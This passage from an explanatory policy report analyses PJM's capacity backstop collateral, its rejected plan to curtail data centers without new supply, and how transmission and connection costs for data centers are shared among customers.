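A 15-year contract is worth little to a bank if the suppliers funding it might stop paying. The July design therefore required suppliers to provide $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt assigned to them, which would have totaled about $10.2 billion for the full 6,831 MW.

The collateral was very large compared with the likely charges. With a contract price of $555 and an auction price of $325, the top-up costs about $84,000 per megawatt each year, so the collateral would have covered almost 18 years of payments on a contract that lasts at most 15. A supplier assigned 100 MW would have needed $150 million in collateral for a yearly charge of $8.4 million. If the auction price fell to $50, the same collateral would cover only about eight years, which helps explain why PJM wanted so much.

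Large utilities might manage this, but a small retailer could struggle, and customers would pay for part of the financing. In October PJM proposed a lower uniform rate and different payment terms. Lower collateral makes the purchase cheaper for suppliers but leaves more risk with everyone else. Under the July rules, if one supplier fails to pay, the others sharing the cost have to make up the difference.

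Developers would have to provide much less collateral. Each bid would require 20 percent of three years of contract payments, or about $12.2 million for 100 MW at $555 per megawatt-day. If the plant is late, the developer would pay 20 percent of the contract price for each year of delay, unless the only cause is unfinished work on the grid. After three years of delay, PJM would cancel the contract.

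The collateral may not be enough to make developers finish their plants. A gas plant that counts for 100 MW of unforced capacity would cost about $380 million at $3,000 per kilowatt, and the collateral is only about 3 percent of that. A developer whose construction costs rise by 20 percent could lose less by abandoning the plant than by building it. Customers would not owe top-ups for a plant that never opens, but they would have spent several years counting on it.

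Developers carry the risk that PJM changes how it rates their type of plant. If a developer promises 100 MW and PJM later credits its batteries with only 80 MW, the developer gets paid for 80 MW. That protects customers from paying for capacity they don't receive. But developers will probably ask for higher prices to cover the risk, since PJM has changed its ratings substantially in recent years.

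PJM also had to consider what happens if part of the region leaves, as Pennsylvania's governor had threatened. If an area left after PJM had signed 15-year contracts, the remaining customers would have to cover the cost. The July rules would have made a departing transmission owner pay its area's remaining obligation in advance.

PJM apparently meant the full contract value, without subtracting what the plants would earn in the auction. For an area responsible for 1,000 MW at $555 with ten years left, that is about $2.0 billion. The top-ups over those years would cost only about $840 million if the auction price stayed at $325. A payment that large would discourage any area from leaving.

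A transmission owner with contracted plants in its area would also have had to pay to keep the plants connected to PJM's market, take over their contracts or pay off what remained of them. Under the October version, suppliers would instead stay responsible for their charges until the contracts end. This seems fairer because suppliers owe the top-ups, but it could still be hard to collect from a small retailer that has gone out of business.

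### If the expected data centers never open

Jefferies' low estimate of 630 MW is 9 percent of the original target. PJM still estimates the shortfall at about 6,800 MW but says it will recalculate it before the purchase.

If the low estimate is right, FERC's delay saved customers from a serious mistake. Under the July rules, PJM would have started from the auction shortfall and subtracted only new supply that had already been arranged. Without such reductions, it could have bought about 6,200 MW too much. The top-ups on that excess would cost about $520 million a year at an auction price of $325, and about $1.1 billion if the price fell to $50, which is more likely when expected demand fails to appear.

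Under the July design, customers in the zone that expected the data centers would pay most of the cost of overestimating demand. In the earlier example, if only 1,000 MW of the 3,000 MW expected in zone A opens, the zone still owes $75 million a year because its share is fixed.

If the state has assigned the cost to new data centers, the ones that opened owe $75,000 per megawatt instead of $25,000. They could reasonably object to paying for their competitors' canceled projects. If the zone divides the cost by peak demand, the new data centers pay about $3.6 million and everyone else pays $71.4 million. If no new data centers open, existing customers pay the full cost.

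A fixed share protects zone B, whose customers had no part in zone A's forecast. It also gives zone A's utility a reason to demand proof before it reports a project. But the utility's customers pay most of the cost of a bad forecast, so the incentive works only if regulators make the utility or the data center company bear some of the loss.

Counting only firm growth should reduce the problem, depending on how much money backs each commitment. A 1,000 MW data center needs 940 MW of capacity. At an auction price of $325, the top-ups on that capacity come to about $79 million a year, so a $50 million deposit would cover less than eight months.

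The Energy Department suggested tracking projects, which would show which companies had canceled. But that wouldn't help much if a company had no assets in the region and had never signed a contract to pay.

Howland reported that the consultancy ICF thinks the October version reduces the risks for utilities. The lower collateral and updated growth figures support that view, and a smaller purchase would also reduce the risk for utilities' customers.

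The new forecasts could also be too low. If PJM buys 630 MW in May 2027 and the data centers open as originally planned, most of the gap will remain. PJM has proposed a single purchase, so it would need FERC's permission to buy more, and plants that won contracts in a second round would open even later.

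## The plan to curtail data centers that bring no new supply

Some plants in PJM's backstop procurement may not open until 2032, while a data center can connect in two or three years. PJM also planned to let data centers connect despite the shortage, but to cut their power first when supply ran short unless they brought new capacity. FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9, 2026, less than eight months before the start of the 2027/28 delivery year, the first for which PJM bought too little capacity.

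### From "connect and manage" to the July decision

The board's January letter only outlined the "connect and manage" plan. On March 25 the board told PJM to develop it into a framework that would let large loads connect subject to curtailment, with the stated aim of protecting residential customers.

The market monitor wanted a stricter approach and filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could turn large loads away. FERC denied the complaint in March, RTO Insider reported. FERC said it was already considering the issues in other cases. That left curtailment as the main way for PJM to connect data centers it did not have the capacity to serve.

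The board approved a detailed version on July 27 under a new name, Interim Resource Adequacy Service. In the industry, "resource adequacy" means having enough supply to meet demand. The service was interim because it would last only until a data center had new capacity to supply it. In its August 13 filing at FERC, PJM (2026) said it dropped the old name partly to avoid confusion with a separate FERC case about how large loads connect to the grid.

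### Which data centers would lose power, and when

The plan covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that enter service after June 1, 2027. Affiliated buildings within a mile of each other would count as one site, so a company could not avoid the rule by splitting a campus into 40 MW pieces.

The start date exempted every data center already running and any that opened in the next ten months. The wording also appears to exempt expansions at sites that were already large. The rule would have covered a 40 MW data center that grew to 200 MW after June 2027, but apparently not one that grew from 60 MW to 220 MW. Developers would have had good reason to expand their existing campuses.

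PJM would have kept a registry of large loads to administer the plan. The registry would have recorded each new customer's location and service area, and whether it had its own power supply (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*).

PJM could use the service only in a delivery year when new large loads without new capacity had left the region short. Even then, it could act only if it expected too little supply to maintain its reserves, or if a transmission problem threatened to cause cascading outages. It would then tell the local distribution utility how many megawatts to cut, up to the demand of the new large loads in that utility's area that had no capacity of their own. If an area had 1,200 MW of new large loads and new capacity covered 500 MW of them, PJM could order a cut of up to 700 MW.

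These cuts would come before PJM called on the factories and shops that it pays to reduce demand in a shortage. If PJM used those customers' reductions to supply new data centers, less would be left for everyone else. A data center could respond by using less power or, according to a July summary by PJM (2026), by switching to backup supply on site. PJM also proposed to pay for the reductions, whereas its 2025 version had excused data centers from capacity charges.

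The distribution utility, not PJM, would choose which customers to cut, under a plan approved by its state. PJM expected the registry to help utilities and states write those plans. This arrangement was meant to keep PJM within federal authority, but it also made the protection for households uncertain. PJM could match the size of the cut to the data centers in an area, but only the state could ensure that those data centers were the customers cut. Paula Conboy, the board's chair, acknowledged a similar limit on charging data centers for costs, writing that "state action will be essential".

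The service would not have applied in the territories of utilities that leave the auction and supply all their own capacity.

### Bringing new capacity to avoid curtailment

A data center could avoid these cuts under what PJM called Bring Your Own New Capacity. Its supplier would need enough new unforced capacity to match the data center's demand. Capacity that PJM assigned to the data center from the backstop procurement would also count. If the new capacity covered only part of the demand, the rest could still be cut.

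A data center got no credit for a new plant until the plant had sold its capacity in one of PJM's auctions, even if the contract was already signed. If a data center opened in 2028 and its gas plant was ready for the delivery year starting in 2031, the data center would be exposed to curtailment for three years, even though it had paid for a plant. That is reasonable, since a plant under construction can't help in a shortage. The rule would also have given companies a reason to prefer batteries or upgrades that could open sooner.

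PJM would have fixed the plant's reliability credit in the first year of the arrangement. If PJM had credited a battery with 100 MW and later lowered its rating to 80 MW, the data center would apparently have kept credit for the full 100 MW. A fixed credit would have made contracts easier to sign, but other customers' reserves would have had to cover the missing 20 MW.

Data center companies told PJM that they needed to know the curtailment rules before they could finalize contracts for new capacity. A company can't decide what a new plant is worth to it without knowing how often it would otherwise lose power.

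### Whether the auction should count these data centers

The part of the plan that could most affect household bills concerned PJM's demand forecast. If data centers without new supply stay in the forecast, PJM tries to buy capacity for them, which raises the price for everyone. If the region still comes up short, those data centers would be the first to lose power, and households would be paying more because PJM had tried to buy capacity it could not get.

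If PJM takes the data centers out of the forecast, they could get nearly normal service without paying for it. A data center that loses power for 50 hours a year still has it more than 99 percent of the time. For most of that time, it would rely on plants that stay open partly because other customers pay for capacity.

New Jersey's utility commission and PJM disagreed on this point, with the commission concerned about the higher price and PJM about the free service. PJM's board had decided in January to keep the data centers in the auction, but it reversed that decision in July. Under the August filing, PJM would have left new large loads out of the demand curve from the 2029/30 auction onward and added them back once they had new capacity. PJM said it aimed to protect residential customers from higher capacity prices, and cited the January statement by the governors and the White House.

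The July position is more consistent. If PJM plans to cut a customer's power in a shortage, it has little reason to buy capacity for that customer. FERC used similar reasoning in December 2025, when it ordered PJM to offer interruptible service to data centers located beside power plants. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that this service carries no capacity charge because PJM does not have to plan capacity for it. But the customer can use the grid only when there is spare transmission and no emergency, a stricter limit than the one in PJM's plan.

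The effect on bills depends on how much demand leaves the auction. The table gives a rough estimate based on the 2028/29 auction, assuming sellers would have supplied the same capacity at any price.

| Demand left out | Price per MW-day | Monthly cost of 3 kW |
|---|---|---|
| None | $325 | $29.25 |
| 5,000 MW | $325 | $29.25 |
| 9,000 MW | About $310 | About $28 |
| 10,000 MW | About $250 | About $23 |
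| 12,000 MW | $175 (the floor) | $15.75 |

The price begins to fall near 9,000 MW and reaches the floor at about 12,000 MW. The actual drop would be smaller, because some old plants would close as the price fell.

PJM's plan might only just have reached that point. Data center demand in the auction forecasts rose by about 4,400 MW between 2027/28 and 2028/29. At that pace, roughly 9,000 MW of data centers would open between June 2027 and the summer of 2029, the first summer the new demand curve would cover. This is only a rough estimate, because the 2029/30 auction will have different supply and a different forecast. Still, it supports Tom Rutigliano's argument that prices won't fall much while data centers built before 2027 remain exempt.

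### FERC's order of October 9

FERC accepted the 50 MW definition of a large load and the registry, which took effect on October 12. It rejected the curtailment service and the rules on bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, it did so because parts of the plan appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction and PJM had not shown that other parts were reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result but wrote separately.

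The jurisdiction problem arose because most data centers are retail customers, whose service the states regulate. FERC objected that several provisions seemed to put obligations directly on data centers and would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", according to the investor newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026).

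PJM had tried to avoid regulating retail service by giving orders only to utilities. But the plan also defined which customers were eligible for curtailment and how they could avoid it. The more precisely PJM identifies the data centers that should lose power, the more its rules resemble retail regulation. But if it only tells a utility to cut 700 MW, a state could let the utility cut power to a neighborhood instead.

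PJM had argued that the rule would not be discriminatory because new large loads are a class of their own, the rule would apply only when they had caused a shortage, and any of them could avoid it by bringing capacity. These are good arguments for treating a 500 MW data center differently from a house. They are weaker for treating two data centers of the same size differently because one opens in May 2027 and the other in July. The later one would lose power first, even though both would add to the same shortage.

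PJM also pointed out that FERC had accepted a similar service in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. As PJM describes it, that service lets a supplier with a very large customer receive power that can be interrupted until new plants or lines are ready. PJM's version, by contrast, would have applied by default to every new large load without its own capacity.

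PJM had invited FERC to accept the plan in pieces, which helps explain why the registry survived. But PJM had warned that it could not change the demand curve without the rules on new capacity, because it needed those rules to decide which data centers to add back. FERC rejected the capacity rules, so the data centers stayed in the forecast for the December 2026 auction. The consumer advocates who asked in November for a delay were seeking the same result that PJM had proposed in August, by other means.

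FERC left PJM free to file a new version. PJM made its next large-load filing in November, in response to a separate case about grid connections that FERC had opened in June. PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). That could help a data center and its plant open at about the same time, but it doesn't settle who loses power if the plant is late.

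For now, PJM would have to rely on its existing emergency procedures in a shortage. It can pay customers to reduce demand and, as a last resort, order utilities to cut power under their own plans. States don't need FERC's permission to make data centers the first to lose power under those plans. PJM's August filing mentions that Virginia's utility regulator has announced workshops on the subject.

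Gayed thinks FERC was right, because private contracts can add supply without a mandate. His example is a deal that Google and Constellation announced three days before the order. Google will buy the output of 890 MW of upgrades at 11 nuclear units for 20 years, and Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion. The first upgrade should be ready by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

Google's deal is good evidence that a rich company will pay for new capacity. The upgrades cost about $4.8 million per megawatt, which capacity revenue alone would take roughly 41 years to cover at the capped price, so they need the contract or a great deal of energy revenue. But Google also agreed to buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants. Only about a quarter of the combined 3,590 MW is new, and PJM's rejected rules would have given credit only for the new capacity.

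### How much demand could connect with short interruptions

The case for curtailment is that the grid rarely runs at full capacity. A region builds enough power plants for the few hours when demand is highest, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the year. A data center that could stay off the grid during those peak hours would require far fewer new plants.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load the grid could take if that load were cut at peak times. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regions that cover nearly all of the country. They added a constant new load to each hour and, whenever the total exceeded the region's past seasonal peak, cut the new load by the excess. They then raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could have used in a year.

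The regions could together add 76 GW, about a tenth of the national peak, with cuts of 0.25 percent. This is the national total, though people sometimes attribute it to PJM. The study's estimate for PJM is 18 GW with cuts of 0.5 percent, the largest of any region. That is slightly more than the 16.4 GW of data center growth in PJM's forecast for 2028/29.

A cut of 0.25 percent equals about 22 hours a year with the data center completely off. But most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours a year on average. The average interruption would last 1.7 hours.

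The study was a first estimate of the room for new demand, and it left out several things that matter in PJM. It assumed that a region could always supply as much as it did at its past peak, although plants close and break down. It did not model transmission limits, which could prevent spare power in Ohio from reaching Virginia. Some of the room has also been used up since 2024, because new data centers have connected and supply has barely grown. The 18 GW estimate suggests that flexibility could cover a large part of the growth, but it is too rough for PJM to plan around.

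The Johns Hopkins University study by Dvorkin and Silverman, which Lahvis and colleagues cite, modeled PJM itself. It found that flexible connections would save $15 to $16 billion a year, nearly as much as the total cost of the 2028/29 capacity auction.

Avoided power plants can explain only part of that saving at the growth PJM expects in the next few years. At Brattle's estimate of $513 per MW-day for a new turbine, capacity for 16.4 GW of data centers would cost about $3 billion a year. The full saving must depend on much more growth, or on other costs such as energy, transmission or outages. The saving is also for the system as a whole, so household bills might hardly change if the data centers kept most of it.

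### Backup generators, air permits and idle servers

A data center's cheapest way to get through a short interruption is usually to run the backup generators it already has. PJM estimated in 2025 that diesel costs less than capacity unless the generators run for more than 417 hours a year. Cuts of 0.5 percent over a year are equivalent to 44 hours of full interruption, which would require about $12,400 of diesel per megawatt.

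Air pollution rules may limit data centers' use of backup generators during a curtailment. Federal rules let emergency generators run as long as necessary in a real emergency, but limit testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down an exemption that had let owners run them for emergency demand-reduction programs. PJM's plan would have cut power to data centers before calling on those programs, so some cuts might not count as emergencies. The owner would have a strong case for running its generators if the utility disconnected the site, but a weaker one if the utility only asked the site to switch to them.

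An owner can apply for a permit to run diesel generators for more hours, but may have to install pollution controls first. Neighbors also have reason to object, because shortages often come on hot afternoons, when the air is already bad, and a cluster of data centers could start hundreds of generators at once.

Without generators, a data center has to stop some of its work. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimated that a 1 GW data center costs about $30 billion to build. Spread over ten years of continuous use, that is about $340 per megawatt-hour, or about $680 if the equipment lasts only five years. Idling for 44 hours a year would therefore waste $15,000 to $30,000 of equipment time per megawatt. That is much less than the cost of a year of capacity, but the estimate excludes lost sales and any penalties the company owes its customers.

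The cost of curtailment also depends on the work a data center is doing. A company training an AI model can save its progress and resume a few hours later. A hospital's records system or a payment system has to keep running, although the operator may be able to move that work to a data center in another region. Companies that rent space to many customers have less control, because they don't decide what runs on the servers.

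The averages understate how hard long interruptions are to manage. In a severe cold spell, PJM could be short of power every morning and evening for several days, and backup generators would need new fuel deliveries on icy roads. Moving thousands of megawatts of demand off the grid and back can also disturb the grid. In July 2026, FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the national reliability standards, to address the risks of connecting large computing loads. The organization asked in October to register those loads' owners and operators, partly because of concerns about how the loads behave electrically, according to Troutman Energy Report.

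## Who pays for transmission lines and grid connections

Data centers also need power lines, which, unlike power plants, aren't paid for through an auction. A utility builds a line, and FERC lets it recover the cost plus a profit from customers over several decades. A new data center doesn't bid up a price, so other customers pay more only if it adds more to the cost of the grid than it pays.

Transmission makes up roughly 15 percent of a household's bill in Maryland, about the same as capacity, according to *Maryland agencies ask federal regulators to reduce transmission profits* from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel. Transmission rates at three of the state's utilities have risen five- to sixfold since 2010. That period began long before the recent surge in demand, so data centers probably don't explain all of the increase.

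### Connections, local upgrades and regional lines

Serving a data center can require work at three levels.

| Level | Typical work | Who plans it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data center's own connection | A short line, transformers and other equipment at the site | Local utility | Everyone in the utility's zone |
| Local upgrades | Stronger lines and substations nearby | Local utility | Everyone in the utility's zone |
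| Regional lines | High-voltage lines that serve several zones | PJM | All zones, under a formula |

Utilities plan most of the work at the first two levels as "supplemental projects". PJM checks only that these projects don't harm the reliability of the wider grid, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The utility then adds the cost to the total shared across its zone.

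The rules are stricter for power plants than for data centers. A developer who connects a plant generally has to pay for the grid upgrades the plant requires, while a utility that already buys transmission service can add a data center by notifying PJM and amending its service agreement.

Each year, a data center's share of the zone's costs, paid through its supplier, is roughly:

transmission charge = zone's rate per MW × data center's demand at the peak

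Transmission in PJM cost $15.0 billion in 2025, or roughly $93,000 per megawatt of its peak load of about 161,000 MW. At that average rate, a 200 MW data center pays $18.6 million a year.

Suppose the utility recovers 12 percent of the cost of new equipment each year. If connecting the data center costs $100 million, that adds $12 million a year, but other customers pay $6.6 million less because the data center helps pay for the existing grid. If the data center also needs $100 million of local upgrades, the added cost is $24 million a year and other customers pay $5.4 million more.

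### The Union of Concerned Scientists' study

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, estimated in September 2025 that utilities were passing on $4.3 billion of data center connection costs from projects approved in 2024 alone. The estimate covers Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia (*New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs*, 2025).

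For the Union of Concerned Scientists' study *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*, Mike Jacobs used the short descriptions that utilities give PJM of their planned local projects. He identified the projects that connect data centers and traced their costs into PJM's regional plan. He writes that many connections cost between $25 million and $100 million. The costs include new transformers and equipment on the data centers' own property.

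Utilities proposed more than 150 such projects from 2022 through 2024, and Virginia accounted for nearly half the cost, according to Energy Central's *PJM customers paid $4.4B last year for data center transmission upgrade*. Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid* reports that data centers had to pay for their own connections in only 5 percent of projects. Jacobs, quoted in Utility Dive, blames a "regulatory gap". The rules date from when a typical new data center needed less than 10 MW and an ordinary low-voltage connection.

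The $4.3 billion is the total cost of the approved projects, so headlines saying that customers "paid" this amount in one year are wrong. If the annual charge were 12 percent of that cost, customers would pay about $520 million a year once all the equipment was in use. Data centers pay part of that through their own transmission charges. Behr notes that the estimate relies on the limited information utilities reported. A vague project description could lead a researcher to miss a data center or to count equipment that also serves other customers.

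The study still makes a strong case that utilities spread the cost of equipment that serves a single customer among all their customers. It doesn't establish how much other customers lose overall, because it doesn't subtract what data centers contribute to the rest of the grid.

The main argument for shared rates is that large loads help pay for shared transmission costs. The consultancy Concentric Energy Advisors (2026) estimates that if large loads paid only for the upgrades they trigger, other customers in PJM would pay $33 to $47 billion more over 30 years. The estimate covers 20 GW of large loads that open from 2025 to 2030. This is a reason to keep the shared charge, though data centers could also pay for expensive upgrades on top of it.

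*Federal Transmission Pricing Vol. 2* (Americans for Clean Energy Grid, 2026) lists two ways to do this. "Higher of" pricing charges a customer the greater of the shared rate and the cost of its own upgrades. "And" pricing charges both in some form. The table applies the simplest version of each to the 200 MW data center.

| Pricing rule | Yearly charge for $100 million of work | Yearly charge for $200 million of work |
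|---|---|---|
| Shared rate only | $18.6 million | $18.6 million |
| Own upgrades only | $12 million | $24 million |
| Higher of the two | $18.6 million | $24 million |
| Both | $30.6 million | $42.6 million |

"Higher of" pricing is enough to keep other customers from losing money on the work. Charging data centers both amounts would lower other customers' bills further, but data center companies could reasonably object to paying for a new substation and also a full share of everyone else's.

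### How PJM divides the cost of regional lines

For large regional projects, PJM bases half of each zone's share on peak demand and half on how much its models expect the zone's customers to use the line:

zone's share = ½ × share of peak demand + ½ × share of modeled use

The formula covers lines of 500 kilovolts or more, certain paired 345-kilovolt lines and lower-voltage equipment that supports them. PJM assigns the costs of other regional reliability projects based only on modeled use.

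Suppose, for simplicity, that the region has only two zones. New data centers in zone A overload the existing lines, so PJM plans a new line that costs $100 million a year.

| | Zone A | Zone B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 40,000 MW | 60,000 MW |
| Share of peak demand | 40% | 60% |
| Share of modeled use | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cost | 60% | 40% |

Customers in zone B pay $40 million a year for a line that nobody would have built without zone A's data centers. If those data centers account for 4,000 MW, or a tenth, of zone A's peak demand, and the zone's $60 million share is split in proportion to peak demand, they pay $6 million. Other customers in the two zones pay the remaining $94 million.

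PJM updates the shares every year. As zone A's data centers grow, its peak demand and modeled use rise, so zone B's share falls. But zone B will always pay something, because PJM splits half the cost by peak demand.

PJM used to charge the zones whose demand was overloading the existing lines. PJM's *Motion to Dismiss, Conditional Motion to Intervene, and Answer* (2026) describes several problems FERC found with that approach. One was that it could put the whole cost on whoever happened to cause the overload. If ordinary growth uses 950 MW of a 1,000 MW line and a data center then adds 100 MW, the data center triggers the upgrade although others used most of the capacity. Another was that it fixed each zone's share at the start, while a line may last 40 years or more and serve different customers over that time.

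FERC also decided that stronger high-voltage lines benefit everyone on a connected grid by improving reliability and giving them access to more power plants. A federal appeals court upheld the current formula in 2022. The court considered a dispute over a 50:50 or 60:40 split to be a quibble about precision.

Identifying who caused an overload is easier when one type of customer accounts for most of the growth, but it is still hard to predict who will use a line in 2060. Transmission owners have been willing to depart from an equal split. In April 2026, the PJM Transmission Owners' *Notice of PJM TOs Consultation with MC* (2026) proposed dividing only 15 percent of the cost of some projects in PJM's long-term plan according to peak demand.

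### Maryland's complaint about $22 billion of new lines

In May 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) asked FERC to throw out the formula for lines that data centers make necessary. Its complaint covers projects from three rounds of PJM's regional planning.

| Planning round | Total cost | Maryland's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.1 billion | $628 million |
| 2024 | $5.3 billion | $533 million |
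| 2025 | $11.8 billion | $839 million |
| Total | $22.3 billion | $2.0 billion |

The office expects Maryland customers to pay $1.6 billion of this over the next ten years and to keep paying for decades. Particle.news' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM at FERC* reports an average of about $345 per household over those ten years, or just under $3 a month. That is far less than the recent increase in capacity costs, but it could grow. In a study for the office, Synapse Energy Economics projects that Maryland could become responsible for another $5.4 billion of lines built from 2031 to 2035, compared with $7.1 billion over the previous 20 years.

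There is no official figure for data centers' share of the $22 billion. The office says data centers "overwhelmingly" drove the projects. PJM says it plans for demand growth, plant closures and changing power flows together and doesn't assign individual lines to types of customer. Buckeye, an Ohio electric cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That would be more than half of the $22 billion if it covers the same projects.

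How much other customers pay depends heavily on the share of these projects that data centers caused. At 12 percent a year, $22.3 billion of lines cost about $2.7 billion annually. The 16,436 MW of data center growth forecast for 2028/29 would bring in about $1.5 billion a year in transmission charges at the 2025 average rate. If data centers caused all of these projects, other customers would pay about $1.1 billion a year more, before counting connections and local upgrades. If data centers caused half, other customers would roughly break even. This comparison is rough, partly because some of the lines will also serve data centers that open after 2028.

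The half of the formula based on modeled use accounts for $1.3 billion of Maryland's share, and the half that spreads costs by peak demand accounts for $679 million. Basing the whole formula on modeled use could therefore raise Maryland's bill. The office argues that PJM also applies the model incorrectly and relies on speculative demand forecasts.

PJM replies that Maryland depends on these lines. The state imports about 40 percent of its energy, and PJM expects plants with roughly 2,000 MW of capacity to close in Maryland and Washington, D.C. It also expects a lot of data center growth in a zone that includes part of western Maryland. These are good reasons for Maryland to pay something. But Maryland has imported power for years, so its imports aren't necessarily why a new line is needed, and modeling who will use the line doesn't show which needs are new.

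The office wants FERC to charge the cost to the zones where the data centers are. In the earlier example, zone A would pay the full $100 million. If the zone divided the cost by peak demand, its data centers would pay $10 million and its other customers would pay $90 million. This would protect households in zone B at the expense of households in zone A. The office's longer-term proposal addresses that problem by charging data centers directly for their continuing use of the grid and for the upgrades they cause, with credits for the upgrades where appropriate.

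PJM also says the complaint should not be directed at it, because only the transmission owners have the right to propose changes to this formula. The office added the transmission owners to its complaint two weeks after filing it.

### Charges for data centers beside power plants

A data center can connect directly to a power plant and draw little from the grid while the plant is running. It may still need the grid when the plant breaks down, so regulators have to decide how much of the grid's cost the data center should pay.

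In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules for these arrangements were unclear and lacked suitable services for data centers that could limit their use of the grid. Besides ordinary full service, it ordered PJM to offer three options:

- A temporary service that PJM can interrupt while utilities finish the upgrades for full service.
- Guaranteed transmission up to a fixed number of megawatts.
- Transmission up to a fixed number of megawatts, without a guarantee.

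FERC wanted to match what these customers pay to how they use the grid. For example, a 500 MW data center might contract for only 100 MW of guaranteed service. If PJM charges the average rate on the contracted amount, the data center would pay $9.3 million a year instead of $46.6 million. It would also need equipment that keeps it from drawing more than its limit.

The lower charge is fair if the limit saves the utility from building for the other 400 MW. If the existing lines could have served the full 500 MW, other customers lose a $37 million annual contribution and avoid little new cost. That loss isn't certain, though, because the data center might not have come without the cheaper option.

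In June 2026, FERC largely upheld its decision, according to Blank Rome (2026). It also set some rates and terms for the new services and told PJM to revise others. In a separate case that month, FERC proposed offering similar services to flexible data centers that are not beside a power plant. Those data centers would choose their own limits, unlike under the curtailment plan that FERC rejected in October.

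### When a data center shrinks, moves or never opens

Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines for a 500 MW data center and recovers the construction cost evenly over 40 years. After 15 years, it still has $187.5 million to recover. If the data center closes then and no other large customer takes over the lines, the utility's other customers have to pay that remainder, which regulators call a stranded cost, plus the utility's profit on it.

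A data center that opens but uses less power than planned creates a similar problem. At 12 percent a year, the $300 million of lines costs $36 million annually. If the data center uses only 200 MW, it pays $18.6 million of that in transmission charges, and other customers cover the remaining $17.4 million.

The danger is greatest where expected growth is large compared with existing demand. AES Ohio, the utility that serves Dayton, forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. If it built for all of that growth and half never came, relatively few other customers would be there to share the cost.

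Customers can start paying for a line before it opens. FERC has let developers of some projects from PJM's 2024 planning round recover costs during construction. It has also let a utility recover its spending on a local project that the utility abandoned when PJM chose a regional line instead.

Some equipment is easier to reuse. A regional line can carry power to other customers, and a new factory or data center may use the spare capacity on a local line. But a substation built on a data center's property may be of little use to anyone else, so the case for payment in advance is strongest for the data center's own connection.

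### FERC's orders of June 2026

On June 18, FERC found that PJM's rules appeared to do too little to prevent these costs from shifting to other customers. It proposed a standard cost recovery agreement between PJM, the transmission owner and whoever buys transmission service for the data center. The buyer would owe a minimum amount based on the megawatts it requested and would have to provide collateral.

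Under such an agreement, the buyer that requested 500 MW could owe $46.6 million a year even if the data center used only 200 MW. But the protection lasts only as long as the agreement, so if the agreement ended after 15 years, the $187.5 million in the earlier example would still be at risk.

The buyer may also be a utility. If the data center it serves closes, the utility still has to pay the minimum, and it may collect the money from households unless it has its own contract with the data center. State rules on minimum payments can help protect households from these charges.

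State rules alone aren't enough because lines often serve customers of several utilities. Kansas regulators told FERC that their minimum payment rules protect customers from the cost of a local data center but not from the cost of regional lines planned for data centers that never open. FERC also wants transmission owners to subtract any payments under these agreements from what they charge everyone else.

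Some utilities, including Commonwealth Edison, PECO and AES Ohio, already have agreements of this kind. The Maryland office complains that many are confidential and that their terms vary widely. FERC Commissioner Judy Chang warned that individually negotiated agreements may not protect customers well enough, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

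FERC also suggested that PJM publish a searchable list of local upgrades for large loads, including the cost of the upgrades. PJM's website lists "load growth" as the reason for many projects but doesn't show which ones serve data centers. A public list would let states identify these costs without the research that the Union of Concerned Scientists had to do.

FERC's June orders to PJM and five other grid operators did not themselves change any rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains. FERC also wrote that it did not intend to question existing formulas for dividing the cost of regional projects.

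Consumer advocates from five states told FERC on July 17 that its order failed to address how PJM divides the cost of grid upgrades (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Their criticism is fair for regional lines. A minimum payment can make a data center's supplier pay its expected share, but if the formula assigns zone B 40 percent of the cost, the minimum payment doesn't change that percentage.

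David Lapp, who heads the Maryland office, was more positive. In Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*, he says the order has the same purpose as his complaint and that PJM should respond by changing the formula.

### PJM's November proposal and the decisions left to FERC

Howland reports that on November 16 PJM proposed one-year joint reviews of large loads and power plants. These reviews could reduce the amount of new equipment the grid needs. Suppose a 500 MW data center and a 500 MW power plant want to connect near each other. If PJM studies them separately, it may find that the data center needs a line to bring power in and the plant needs a line to send power out. In a joint review, it may find that the plant can supply the data center with much less new construction.

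Eolian, an energy developer, told FERC that this problem had already stopped one of its projects in PJM. It said PJM's study left out expected demand nearby and assigned the project upgrades so expensive that Eolian canceled it. Eolian would benefit from lower upgrade costs, but its example shows how separate studies can block a plant that the area needs.

If PJM studies the plant and the data center together and the plant later drops out, the data center may need the line after all, and PJM would have to repeat part of the study. A joint study also can't determine who pays for the upgrades that are still needed.

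FERC still has to decide whether PJM's response is good enough. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC would impose its own solutions if grid operators failed to address its concerns (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

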